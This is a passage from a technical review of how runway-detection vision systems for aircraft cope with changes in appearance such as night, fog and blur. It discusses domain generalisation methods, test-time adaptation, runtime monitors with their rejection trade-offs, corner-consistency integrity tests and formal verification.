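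The team attributes the poor night results of detectors trained only on real images to the lack of night examples. That is plausible, but adding the simulated images also gave the training set ten times as many airports and eleven times as many images in total. The day score rose by 8 points, and night images can hardly be the main reason for that. Subtracting those 8 points from the 28 gained at night would not reliably isolate the effect of night images, because new airports may help more at night, where the first detector had much more room to improve. The published tables have no night score for a detector trained on simulated day images alone, so we can't separate the causes. Training a detector on a different set of 10,000 simulated images, all in daylight, would show how much of the night gain depends on night images.

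Alignment added 0.37 points at night. If each test image shows one runway, finding one more runway raises recall by half a point, which is more than the entire gain. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed could easily differ by more than 0.37 points, so the gain is evidence that alignment works only if it holds up over repeated runs. The team also calls the benefit over simple mixing modest.

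The comparison also tests two changes at once, because the team adapted CARE (conditional alignment and reweighting), which changes both the loss and the sampling of training images. The new sampling alone made performance worse, and the alignment loss compensated. The alignment loss might therefore help more with ordinary sampling, but the team leaves that question for future work.

### Looking for predictors that hold everywhere

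A spurious cue often predicts the label better in some places than in others. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to exploit this. It looks for features φ such that the same classifier w on top of them is the best one in every training environment e:

w minimises R_e(w ∘ φ) for all e

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. An environment could be an airport, a hospital or a renderer.

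Return to the two-feature example, but with training data from two airports. At one, the camera agrees with the label in 95% of images, and at the other in 80%. The best weight on the camera, relative to content, is half the log odds:

- at 95% agreement, ½ ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.47
- at 80% agreement, ½ ln(0.80/0.20) = 0.69

No single weight on the camera is best at both airports, so a perfect invariant method would ignore the camera and use only the content. Ordinary training on equal numbers of images from both airports, where agreement averages 87.5%, would give the camera a weight of 0.97. The resulting classifier is right about 92% of the time on the training mix, but only about 53% of the time if agreement later falls to 5%, while the invariant classifier stays at 84%.

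If both airports had 95% agreement, the best weight would be 1.47 at each. The camera would look just as stable as the content, and IRM would keep it. IRM needs environments in which the cue's reliability differs, so a developer has to know roughly which cue to worry about when dividing the data. Splitting runway images by airport won't expose a cue that every airport shares, such as the rendering style of a single simulator that produced all the images.

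### DomainBed and its successors

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of such methods, but they usually tested each one differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven collections of images, each divided into domains. One collection contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each collection, they hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

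Plain training, which pools the images and minimises the average error, scored 67.0% on average. The eight specialised methods scored between 65.5% and 67.2%, with CORAL at the top and IRM at 66.0%. None beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the three ways the researchers used to choose each method's settings. However, plain training here included colour changes and random crops for most collections, and used a larger network than earlier studies had.

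The results depended heavily on how the settings were chosen. In one collection of handwritten digits, colour is correlated with the label, and the correlation varies by domain, which is the situation IRM was designed for. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. With settings chosen on images from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. So IRM could help, but finding the right settings required images from the domain it was supposed to handle without having seen. A developer choosing λ for a night detector has the same problem, because if they have labelled night images to choose it with, they could also train on them.

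DomainBed is also a weak test of how methods handle strong spurious cues. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, of its collections, only the coloured digits build in a link between environment and label. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) built such links into medical data. Specialised methods clearly beat plain training only when the link was extreme, and even then they did poorly compared with a model trained on data without the link. A team with data like the COVID-19 collections, where the source matched the diagnosis perfectly, would gain more from better data than from a different loss.

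Since 2020, many researchers have switched to large encoders such as CLIP, which they fine-tune, or train further, on their own images. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) repeats the comparison on five DomainBed collections with a CLIP encoder. It also splits the test images by how closely the encoder, before fine-tuning, matched each one to a caption with the correct label. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

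| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Plain fine-tuning made the encoder worse on new domains, probably because it overwrote useful features. CORAL was no better than plain training, as in 2020, but CLIPood was nearly 13 points better, so the 2020 finding no longer holds for every method. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones to keep them close, and also uses the text encoder during training. The most successful methods mostly protect what the encoder has already learned.

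The methods worked much less well on images that the encoder had already matched poorly. Teterwak and colleagues chose the cutoff between well-matched and poorly matched images themselves, but CLIPood's gap of nearly 28 points between the two groups doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. In most collections, images with small objects tended to match worse. This may be a problem for a runway 7 pixels wide, though naming an object is a different task from finding its corners.

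Later studies show smaller gains over stronger versions of plain training. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average of 79.0% for its own method and 74.3% for plain training. In *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025), adding a method to a strong form of plain fine-tuning raises the average from 77.0% to 78.1%. The averages cover different collections, so only the gains within each study are comparable, and the developers of the winning method reported the gains in each case.

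*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) keeps the encoder's weights frozen during training, so the methods it compares differ only in their objective. IRM and plain training score within half a point of each other on all three datasets tested. The paper's new method gains 2 to 4 points, again according to its inventors.

Some of the collections have also become too easy. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a simple linear classifier on a large CLIP encoder correctly classifies 98.6% of the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, which leaves little room for a better method to improve. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that the encoder's pretraining data may already include the test data. With hundreds of millions of web images in pretraining, a "new" domain may not be new to the encoder. Recordings from an aircraft's own camera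 are much less likely to be on the web, so they make a fairer test and probably a harder one.

### Starting from a large pretrained encoder

Object detection is closer to the runway task, and large encoders have made a big difference to it. *GIFT* (2026) compares detectors trained on clear street scenes and tested on copies with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. All use the same type of detection head, the part that turns features into boxes. The scores are AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the last column gives the damaged score divided by the clear one.

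| Detector | Clear images | Damaged images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.2 | 15.4 | 36% |
| AugMix, which blends several edited copies of each image | 39.5 | 18.1 | 46% |
| Training on stylised images | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47% |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder | 44.0 | 29.3 | 67% |
| GIFT, a fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder | 62.7 | 43.5 | 69% |

A detection head trained on top of a frozen DINOv2, Meta's self-supervised encoder, scored nearly twice as high as the standard detector on damaged images. Augmentation and stylised training gained 2 or 3 points on those images and lost about as much or more on clear ones. DINOv2 is also larger and was trained on far more images, so its advantage can't be attributed to the training method alone.

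GIFT fine-tunes the encoder by rotating its weights, which preserves the angles between them, and then rescales individual features. Its inventors argue that preserving this geometry makes the detector robust. But the share of performance kept rises only from 67% to 69%. On this test, GIFT mainly improved the detector overall, and most of the robustness was already in the frozen encoder.

The same method did well on a second collection of street scenes, which covers fog, rain and night, with some of the weather simulated. A standard detector trained on clear daytime scenes scored 56.2 on new scenes of the same kind, 35.8 on clear nights and 14.2 on rainy nights. *GIFT* reports 73.9, 61.7 and 47.1. According to *VFM4SDG* (2026), which also builds on pretrained encoders, detectors lose performance under such severe shifts mainly because they miss objects. In the AVOIDDS aircraft test, the narrowly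 trained detector lost performance in the late afternoon because of false alarms instead, so a developer can't assume which kind of error will grow.

Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a detector built on a frozen encoder scores 65.6 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and 66.4 on COCO-O, a collection with shifted appearance. Such a small difference would have been surprising a few years earlier. The higher score doesn't mean the shift helped, because the two collections contain different pictures. But the encoder has 7 billion parameters, and even the much smaller one in GIFT processed only about five images a second on a desktop graphics card, fewer than the six Daedalean's camera took.

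A pretrained encoder can also introduce cues. Ramos and colleagues found traces of image compression and camera make in many encoders, most strongly in vision-language encoders like CLIP. People outside the company that trained an encoder may not know exactly which images it learned from, which makes it hard to tell what lies outside its training distribution. These road results don't show how accurately an encoder would locate runway corners. A fair test would repeat the Airbus and ISAE-Supaero experiment with the same images and a frozen encoder.

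### Adapting during the flight

All these methods finish before the aircraft takes off. Test-time adaptation continues in use, without labels. *Tempora* (2026) compares nine such methods under time limits. Some only recalculate the averages with which the network normalises its features, so that a run of dark images no longer counts as unusual. Others adjust weights. Tent, for example, changes some of them to lower the entropy of the answers,

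H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to answer k. If the model gives "runway" 60% and "not a runway" 40%, H is 0.67. At 95% and 5%, it is 0.20. Lowering H therefore makes the model more confident, on the assumption that its favoured answer is usually right. If it has mistaken a taxiway for the runway, adaptation makes it more certain of the mistake.

The usual tests are also easier for these methods than a landing approach would be. *Tempora* uses batches of 64 randomly drawn images and resets the model between types of image corruption. At six images a second, a camera takes almost 11 seconds to collect 64 images, during which a light aircraft flying at 35 metres per second covers about 370 metres. Images from an approach are also nearly identical, so their averages reflect the particular scene as much as the light. A network that had adapted to a minute of cloud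 might be badly adjusted when the runway appeared.

To get a fixed model approved, the applicant tests one set of weights, perhaps proves something about it, and installs the same set in every aircraft. If the weights change in flight, the evidence for approval no longer describes the model in use. Two aircraft that left the factory with identical models would have different ones after a month on different routes, and investigators could reproduce an error only if the aircraft had recorded its weights at that moment. D'Amour and colleagues found that even a different random seed can change how a model behaves under stress, so it isn't safe to assume that small updates are harmless.

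*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) adjusts only the model's outputs and leaves its weights unchanged. This removes part of the conflict, but the answer for one image still depends on the other images in the batch, so testing each image separately is not enough. An attacker can also exploit this dependence, because a manipulated image can affect the answers for others. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) examines this risk.

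Memory alone doesn't rule out approval. A navigation filter also combines earlier measurements with new ones, but engineers can calculate from its equations how far a bad measurement can shift the result. An applicant would likewise need to show how far an adaptive network's outputs or weights can move, and how it performs throughout that range. Until someone can show this, it is easier to record the difficult images in flight, retrain on the ground and submit the result as a new fixed model with its own tests.

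## Can a monitor catch a shift while the system is running?

A runtime monitor checks a vision system while it is in use and rejects any image or answer that looks unsafe. If a runway detector is still unreliable at dusk after training, a monitor could at least keep the aircraft from following it then. The correct answer isn't available during an approach, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error.

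### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three kinds by what they check and tests one of each on a runway detector.

An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is operating under the conditions the model was designed for, usually with simple rules and data from other sensors. This study's monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with a landing cone, which runs from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres to 150 metres) before the runway and allows, for instance, up to 10 degrees of roll. The written ODD also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor can't check these conditions because the LARD images have no weather data.

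An OOD monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. It does this before the detector processes the image, so the result doesn't depend on how good the detector is.

A model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular model is failing, either in its internal values or in its output. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as

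D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the correct answer for image x. Retraining changes f and therefore its scope, so each new version of a detector needs its monitor fitted and tested again.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) reports a flight test of an operational design domain (ODD) monitor. The team at the German Aerospace Center wants an air taxi to check its landing pad for people, so it flew a drone over an airfield with mannequins on the ground. The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. On 587 labelled images from all the flights, the detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51. On the images inside the ODD, these rose to 0.96 and 0.87.

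The improvement is so large partly because the team deliberately flew some missions at 10 or 80 metres, or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. All the flights took place in good daylight over one airfield. The rules cover only height, speed and angle, so they caught changes in geometry but would not have caught a change in the light.

### Four numbers for each image

To detect changes in appearance, Torens and colleagues compute four properties of each image, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

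- Brightness is the average grey value divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
- Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels with grey value i, divided by its maximum of 8.
- Edges is the share of pixels that reach a value of 25 after a Laplace filter, which responds to sudden changes in brightness.

Entropy serves as a proxy for contrast. If the pixels are spread evenly over 120 grey levels, H is log₂ 120, or 6.9, which scales to 0.86. If haze compresses the same scene into 20 levels, the scaled entropy falls to 0.54.

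The researchers calculate these numbers for every training image, fit a curve called a beta distribution to each property, and set limits at the extremes, where they had too few examples to trust the network. Dario and colleagues use the same method, give 1% as an example of a limit, and reject an image if any of the four properties is outside its range. If the monitor cuts off 1% at both ends of each property's distribution, and the properties are independent, it rejects about 8% (1 − 0.98⁴) of images just like the training ones.

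Separate limits can also miss an odd combination of ordinary values, so Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance as well:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x holds the properties of the new image, μ their averages in training, and C their variances and correlations. Suppose entropy and edges have a correlation of 0.9 in training, because pictures with strong contrast also have many edges. An image in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has a distance of 1.5. If entropy is 1.5 above average and edges are 1.5 below, the distance is 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself. A slightly blurred picture of a high-contrast scene might have these values.

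On their last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01 with the tape on and never fell below 0.1 on the comparison flights. Any limit between these values would have separated the taped flight from the comparison flights perfectly. However, the researchers tested one kind of blur on one flight and looked for a difference after they had the images, so this isn't evidence that the edge value can detect every kind of blur.

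### Scores from inside the network

A monitor can also apply the Mahalanobis distance to a network's internal values, or features, and flag an image as suspicious if its features lie far from those of the training images. Researchers often call this OOD detection. Dario and colleagues classify it as model-scope monitoring, because unusual features could come from an unusual image or from an error in how the network processes an ordinary one.

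The energy score uses the raw scores zₖ that a classifier gives to each possible answer before it turns them into probabilities:

E = −ln Σ exp(zₖ)

If the raw scores for two classes are 10 and 6, the classifier gives the top class a probability of 98%. Scores of 4 and 0 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The energy, however, is about −10 for the first pair and −4 for the second. Familiar images tend to produce high raw scores and therefore low energy, so a monitor can reject images with energy above some limit even when the classifier assigns a high probability to its answer.

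A box monitor is simpler still. It stores the lowest and highest level each internal value reached on the training images, and it rejects a new image if any value falls outside its range. A single box around all the training images would contain a lot of empty space, so some versions, including the one Dario and colleagues use, first group similar images and draw a box around each group.

A monitor should be built only from training images that the model classifies correctly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training sets often include images the model gets wrong. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but these tended to be outliers that stretched the monitor's boxes. Over 54 combinations of network and test data, leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from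 75% to 77% and hardly changed its precision.

Most such scores were made for classifiers, and Dario and colleagues note that far fewer exist for object detectors. (The detector that Daedalean evaluated after its Florida flights used the predicted uncertainty of four networks instead.)

### Checking the corners against one another

A landing system offers another check, because it knows the real shape of the runway. Satellite navigation receivers have long used a similar method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all the signals agree on one position. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, apply the idea to runway corners. Once the solver has found the best-fitting camera pose, the system calculates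 where the four corners should appear from that pose. It then compares these positions with the network's predictions, and adds up the squared differences r after dividing each by σ, the error that the network itself predicts for that coordinate:

T = Σ (r / σ)²

Eight coordinates for six unknowns leave two pieces of information for checking. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the predicted σ, T follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the chance that it exceeds a limit t is exp(−t/2). A designer who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 images would set t at 13.8. (The paper's pseudocode has the final comparison the wrong way round. Its text describes the test as above.)

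In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No camera position could make the runway look like that, so the differences were large and the test failed. Valentin and colleagues then added the same 184-metre error to all their LARD validation images, and the values of T were clearly separate from the normal ones.

The test depends on an accurate σ. On the validation images, σ was slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest raising it by about 20%. Without that correction, false alarms at a limit of 13.8 would rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 120. A change of airport could have a much bigger effect. The validation images were a random fifth of the LARD training images, so they probably show many of the runways the network trained on. On unfamiliar runways, 27% of the errors of Daedalean's network fell within its margins, instead of the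 expected 68%. If a corner network were equally overconfident, its real errors would be about 2.9 times the predicted ones, and the test would reject about 44% of images even without any gross mistake. Those alarms would still warn the crew that the network had become less accurate.

The test can miss a more dangerous failure, in which all four corners shift together and another pose fits them perfectly. For example, a detector that mistakes a parallel runway of the same size for the intended one gives four consistent corners, but the resulting position is wrong by the distance between the runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect perfectly correlated errors and still needs validation on real images.

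*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, a follow-up from the same group, calculates how wrong the pose could be even after the test has passed. For each direction j, the bound is

PLⱼ = gⱼ · λ + k · σⱼ

The term k · σⱼ covers ordinary noise. In the other term, λ is the size of fault that the test would miss with a small, chosen probability, and gⱼ converts it into the worst resulting error in direction j. If the bound exceeds the alert limit, the largest error that is safe at that moment, the system counts as unavailable and the crew relies on other instruments.

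With four corners and an unknown attitude, this bound covers only faults in a single corner, since the three remaining corners give exactly the six numbers needed for the pose. A misplaced runway end involves two corners, so the bound doesn't cover it. The test did catch the 184-metre error, but it could miss other two-corner errors. According to *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019), early methods for satellites also assumed at most one faulty measurement, whereas a single faulty point in an image corrupts two or three measurements.

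The calculation also requires an estimate of how often corners fail. Satellite operators have records of past faults, but no such records exist for neural networks, so the researchers assume that every corner fails independently and equally often. Fog or glare is likely to affect several corners at once, so the independence assumption is weakest when the image's appearance changes.

### Three monitors on 2,212 runway images

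Dario and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of monitors in operation. They fine-tuned a small YOLOv5 detector on 6,410 simulated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 simulated images of 79 other runways. Each test image contains one runway, and a predicted box had to reach an IoU of 0.7 to count as correct. If the detector missed the runway or reported a false one, the whole image counted as an error.

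They score a monitor by three shares of all images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the model was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model was right and the monitor rejected the image anyway.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, here 20.2%. The reported recall of 0.781 is slightly inconsistent with this figure, since it would imply an error rate of at least 21.9% with one runway per image. Safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of images rejected. The last two columns of the table follow from these sums.

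| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| OOD and model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 18.0% |
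| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, which sounds useful. But they did so by rejecting 41% of all images, and the error rate among the images they accepted fell only from 20.2% to

10.5 / (100 − 40.8) ≈ 17.7%

Rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught 8.2 points of error, compared with the actual 9.7. The OOD monitor on its own caught 4.1 points, while random rejection would have caught 3.9. Only the model-scope monitor clearly did better than chance, catching 4.0 points compared with 2.1 for random rejection.

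The gain from using all three monitors is close to the sum of their individual gains, so they do complement each other, as Dario and colleagues emphasise. But three unrelated monitors that each caught about a fifth of the errors would together catch about half of them by chance alone. In the table, the OOD monitor also adds little on these images. Adding it to the other two raises rejections from 28% to 41% but does not change the error rate among accepted images.

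Adding the OOD monitor still lowers the residual hazard, from 12.7% to 10.5%, because the aircraft uses fewer images. Rejecting every image would bring the hazard to zero, but the system would never be available. Dario and colleagues say that availability remains too low for safety-critical use.

The ODD monitor should be judged by a different standard from the other two, because it is meant to keep the detector within the conditions for which its developers have evidence. If it rejects a correct detection made outside the landing cone, the rejection counts against it in the table, even though the monitor worked as designed.

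### Fog, frosted blur and noise

All 2,212 images were made in clear daylight, so they contain little for an OOD monitor to detect. Dario and colleagues therefore applied five kinds of corruption to them, each at three strengths. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes. The table shows how the OOD monitor, which uses four image properties, performed on some of the corrupted images.

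| Images | Detector wrong | Images rejected | Errors caught | Errors missed | Rejected needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20.2% | 19.1% | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 100% | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% |
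| Strong noise | 81.6% | 100% | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% |

Guérin and colleagues argue that unfamiliar input is a poor proxy for model error. Results under heavy fog support this argument. The monitor rejected about 95% of the foggy images, but the detector was right on 70% of the rejected images. Under strong noise, rejecting everything was sensible because the detector was wrong four times out of five. But the monitor also rejected nearly everything under light noise, when the detector was still right two times out of three. The rejection rate alone does not distinguish these cases.

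Medium frosted blur is the most worrying case. The detector made almost twice as many errors on these images as on unchanged ones, yet the monitor rejected almost the same share of both. The error rate among the accepted images was 40.6%, slightly higher than with no monitor. Frosted blur probably scrambles the runway's outline while leaving overall brightness, saturation and edges roughly unchanged. The monitor caught every image with medium defocus blur, so a developer who had tested it only on that, or on tape over the lens, would have trusted it far too much.

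The monitor is meant to reject images unlike the training images, so it should have rejected the frosted ones. Better measurements might fix that failure. In fog, the monitor correctly flagged the images as unfamiliar, but the detector is right on most of them, so getting better at recognising unfamiliar images would not help.

Guérin and colleagues separated these two problems by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They tested two network designs on 27 test sets of small photographs and house numbers. Some test sets added new kinds of object, others changed the brightness or blurred the image, and the rest contained images altered to fool the network. Even with new kinds of object, where the network can't be right, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because networks also make mistakes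 on familiar images. It did worse on the other test sets, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The share of errors an OOD detector misses depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose that 2% of a runway detector's images show heavy fog and the rest are like the unchanged ones above. A perfect OOD detector would reject all the foggy images and catch errors on 0.6% of all images. It would miss errors on another 19.8%, which is about 97% of all errors.

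It is also unclear what "unfamiliar" should mean. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There was no obvious point at which the photographs became a different kind of input. Researchers who compare monitors by how well they spot unfamiliar images can choose the wrong one. In these tests, the box monitor caught the most model errors but didn't stand out at recognising unfamiliar images.

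### The case for rejecting unfamiliar images anyway

A developer can still have good reasons to reject a foggy image on which the detector would probably be right. The detector's ODD excludes fog, and only the OOD monitor can enforce that rule because the ODD monitor has no weather data. Dario and colleagues could measure the 70% figure only because they made foggy copies of labelled images. Nobody would have such a figure for an untested kind of haze or lens fault, and the detector might be right on 70% of those images or on 20%.

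The model-scope monitor can't replace this check, because the corruption affects it too. Under strong noise, the monitor rejected only 13% of images while the detector was wrong on 82%, and it rejected a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. One likely reason is that it examines the values behind each box the detector draws, so it has no input when the detector misses the runway. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the model-scope monitor on the rest.

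They also argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because these are rare. Their argument holds if 2% of images show heavy fog. Needless rejections of foggy images would then make up about 1.3% of all images, while needless rejections of ordinary images would make up 14.7%, about eleven times as many. The monitor probably rejects so many ordinary images partly because it learned what is normal from only 22 runways. Training it on images from more airports might reduce these rejections without making it accept more foggy images.

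### Successive images of one approach

Dario and colleagues treat every image separately, but a camera on an aircraft records a continuous sequence. Consecutive images show the same airport through the same lens in nearly the same light, so their rejections are unlikely to be independent. If they were, a system that rejects 41% of images and takes six per second would lose a whole second of guidance only about 0.5% of the time. At the other extreme, the monitor would reject every image on 41% of approaches and none on the others. The same average rejection rate could therefore mean brief gaps on every flight or no guidance at all on many.

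Undetected errors behave the same way. A designer might require three accepted images to agree before the aircraft uses the result. With an error rate of 17.7% among accepted images, all three would be wrong only 0.6% of the time if the errors were independent. But a detector that has mistaken a taxiway for the runway may well do so in all three images. Comparing successive images can't catch an error that repeats in each one, though it can catch a runway that is detected in some images and missed in others.

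A useful test would replay whole approaches and report, for each one, the longest gap in guidance and the longest run of undetected errors. The LARD test images can't be used for this because they are separate views. Dario and colleagues' public code could at least show whether rejections cluster on certain runways.

A sequence of observations can also give earlier warning. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that learn from such sequences to predict that a system is about to leave its ODD. On an approach at sunset, a warning half a minute ahead would be far more useful than a rejection at the moment the detector fails.

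### After a rejection

Rejecting the detector's output makes the flight safer only if the aircraft has a better way to proceed. Torens and colleagues describe a general design, set out in the standard ASTM F3269-21, in which a monitor switches control from a complex function to a simpler recovery function when a limit is exceeded. In their air taxi, the recovery function is a pilot. The system would discard the detector's output and disable the automated landing, and the pilot would see a warning light, the camera image and a count of rejections over the past 30 seconds. In the test flights, the monitor wasn't yet connected to the autopilot. If the pad doesn't seem clear, the air taxi could also hover and look again, or fly to another pad.

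An aeroplane can't hover while its pilot assesses a warning. At 70 metres per second, it covers more than 2 kilometres in 30 seconds. LARD 2.0's approach range ends 280 metres before the runway, which is only 4 seconds away at that speed. A warning that late leaves the pilot very little time, so the safest response would often be to abandon the landing and climb (a go-around). The designer would then have to count each false alarm from the monitor as an unnecessary go-around, which uses fuel and airport capacity and carries some risk.

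The recovery function can be automated. According to Torens and colleagues, a system by He and Schumann that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline can switch to another neural network or to a conventional controller. But a second network trained on the same images may fail in the same light. A completely different fallback can also be unavailable for related reasons. If a vision system backs up degraded satellite positioning, handing control back to satellite positioning doesn't help, and in thick fog the pilot may have no better view than the camera.

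Designers must also decide when the vision system may resume. If it resumes as soon as one image passes, control could switch back and forth several times a second when an image property is close to its limit, which Torens and colleagues call chattering. If it stays off for the rest of the approach, one false alarm makes it unavailable until the next one. A common compromise is to switch off at one limit and switch back on only after a run of images has met a stricter limit. The right length for that run depends on how strongly successive images are correlated, which the single-image tests don't measure.

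## Can robustness to changes of appearance be proved?

Testing shows how a network behaves on the images tested. Formal verification uses the network's weights to try to prove how it behaves on a whole set of images, including those that nobody has rendered or photographed. It has succeeded on a real landing network, but only for simple changes to individual images, such as an even shift in brightness, and no proof so far covers real weather.

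### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network f, a set X of possible inputs and a requirement on the output, usually in the form

h(f(x)) > 0 for every x in X

where h is a linear function. To require that a classifier keeps answering "runway", for example, h would be the score for "runway" minus the score for "no runway". The verifier may prove the requirement or find a counterexample, which is an input in X that violates it. It may also run out of time, or work with bounds too coarse to decide.

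Many networks alternate between linear layers and units called ReLUs, which output max(z, 0) for an input z. If the verifier can establish that z stays positive for every image in X, the unit passes its input on unchanged, and if z stays negative, the unit outputs zero. Units where z can have either sign are harder, because each may require the verifier to consider two cases, and n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

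Complete verifiers work through these cases and always reach an answer if they have enough time, but *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) notes that these verifiers only handle small networks. Incomplete verifiers approximate the difficult units, so they can handle larger networks but sometimes fail to reach an answer. The best current tools start with approximations and split the problem into cases only where they have to.

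Robustness requirements usually compare the network's output on an altered image with its output on the original. A proof then shows only that the output stays the same, and that output may still be wrong. For example, a network that placed every runway in the middle of the frame would pass.

### Three pixels

The choice of X matters as much as the network. Suppose a model scores an image of three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), by

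S = 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃

and answers "runway" when S is positive. It responds to a first pixel brighter than the other two, like white paint beside asphalt. For the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), S is 0.5.

Adding the same brightness b to every pixel changes the score by 2b − b − b = 0, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white.

If each pixel can vary independently by up to ε, the worst case is that the first pixel gets darker by ε and the other two get lighter by ε, which lowers the score by 4ε. With ε = 0.15, the score can fall from 0.5 to −0.1, and the verifier will report the counterexample (0.45, 0.55, 0.45). In that image the paint is darker and the asphalt is lighter, which an even change in brightness can't produce. The counterexample is correct for the set the developer chose, but it is not evidence against the model's robustness to even changes in brightness.

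Much verification research has used independent pixel changes of this kind. As Durand and colleagues point out, a large enough set of them contains the images that a realistic change would produce. But it also contains so many other images that the bounds often become too loose to prove anything.

### Changes with one or two parameters

To verify a network against brightness changes alone, a developer can make the brightness change b the input. A new first layer computes the image x₀ + b, and the original network follows unchanged. The verifier then handles one input instead of thousands. For contrast, the input is α and the new layer computes αx₀. In the three-pixel example, this multiplies the score by α, so the answer stays the same for any positive α. The new layers can also cap pixel values at white, because min(z, 1) equals 1 − max(1 − z, 0), which is a ReLU with some arithmetic around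 it.

Haze is harder to analyse than brightness because its effect depends on distance. In the earlier equation, I = J·t + A(1 − t), t is 0.05^(d/V) at distance d and visibility V. If all three pixels show points 3 kilometres away and visibility is 5 kilometres, the pale light A(1 − t) cancels out just as brightness did, and the score shrinks from 0.5 to 0.08 but stays positive. But in a real image of a runway, some pixels show points much farther away than others. If the first pixel still shows a point at 3 kilometres, the other two show points at 6 kilometres, and A is 0.8, the pixels become roughly 0.767, 0.789 and 0.786, and the score drops to −0.04. This counterexample could occur in flight, and it shows that a model unaffected by changes in brightness can still fail in haze.

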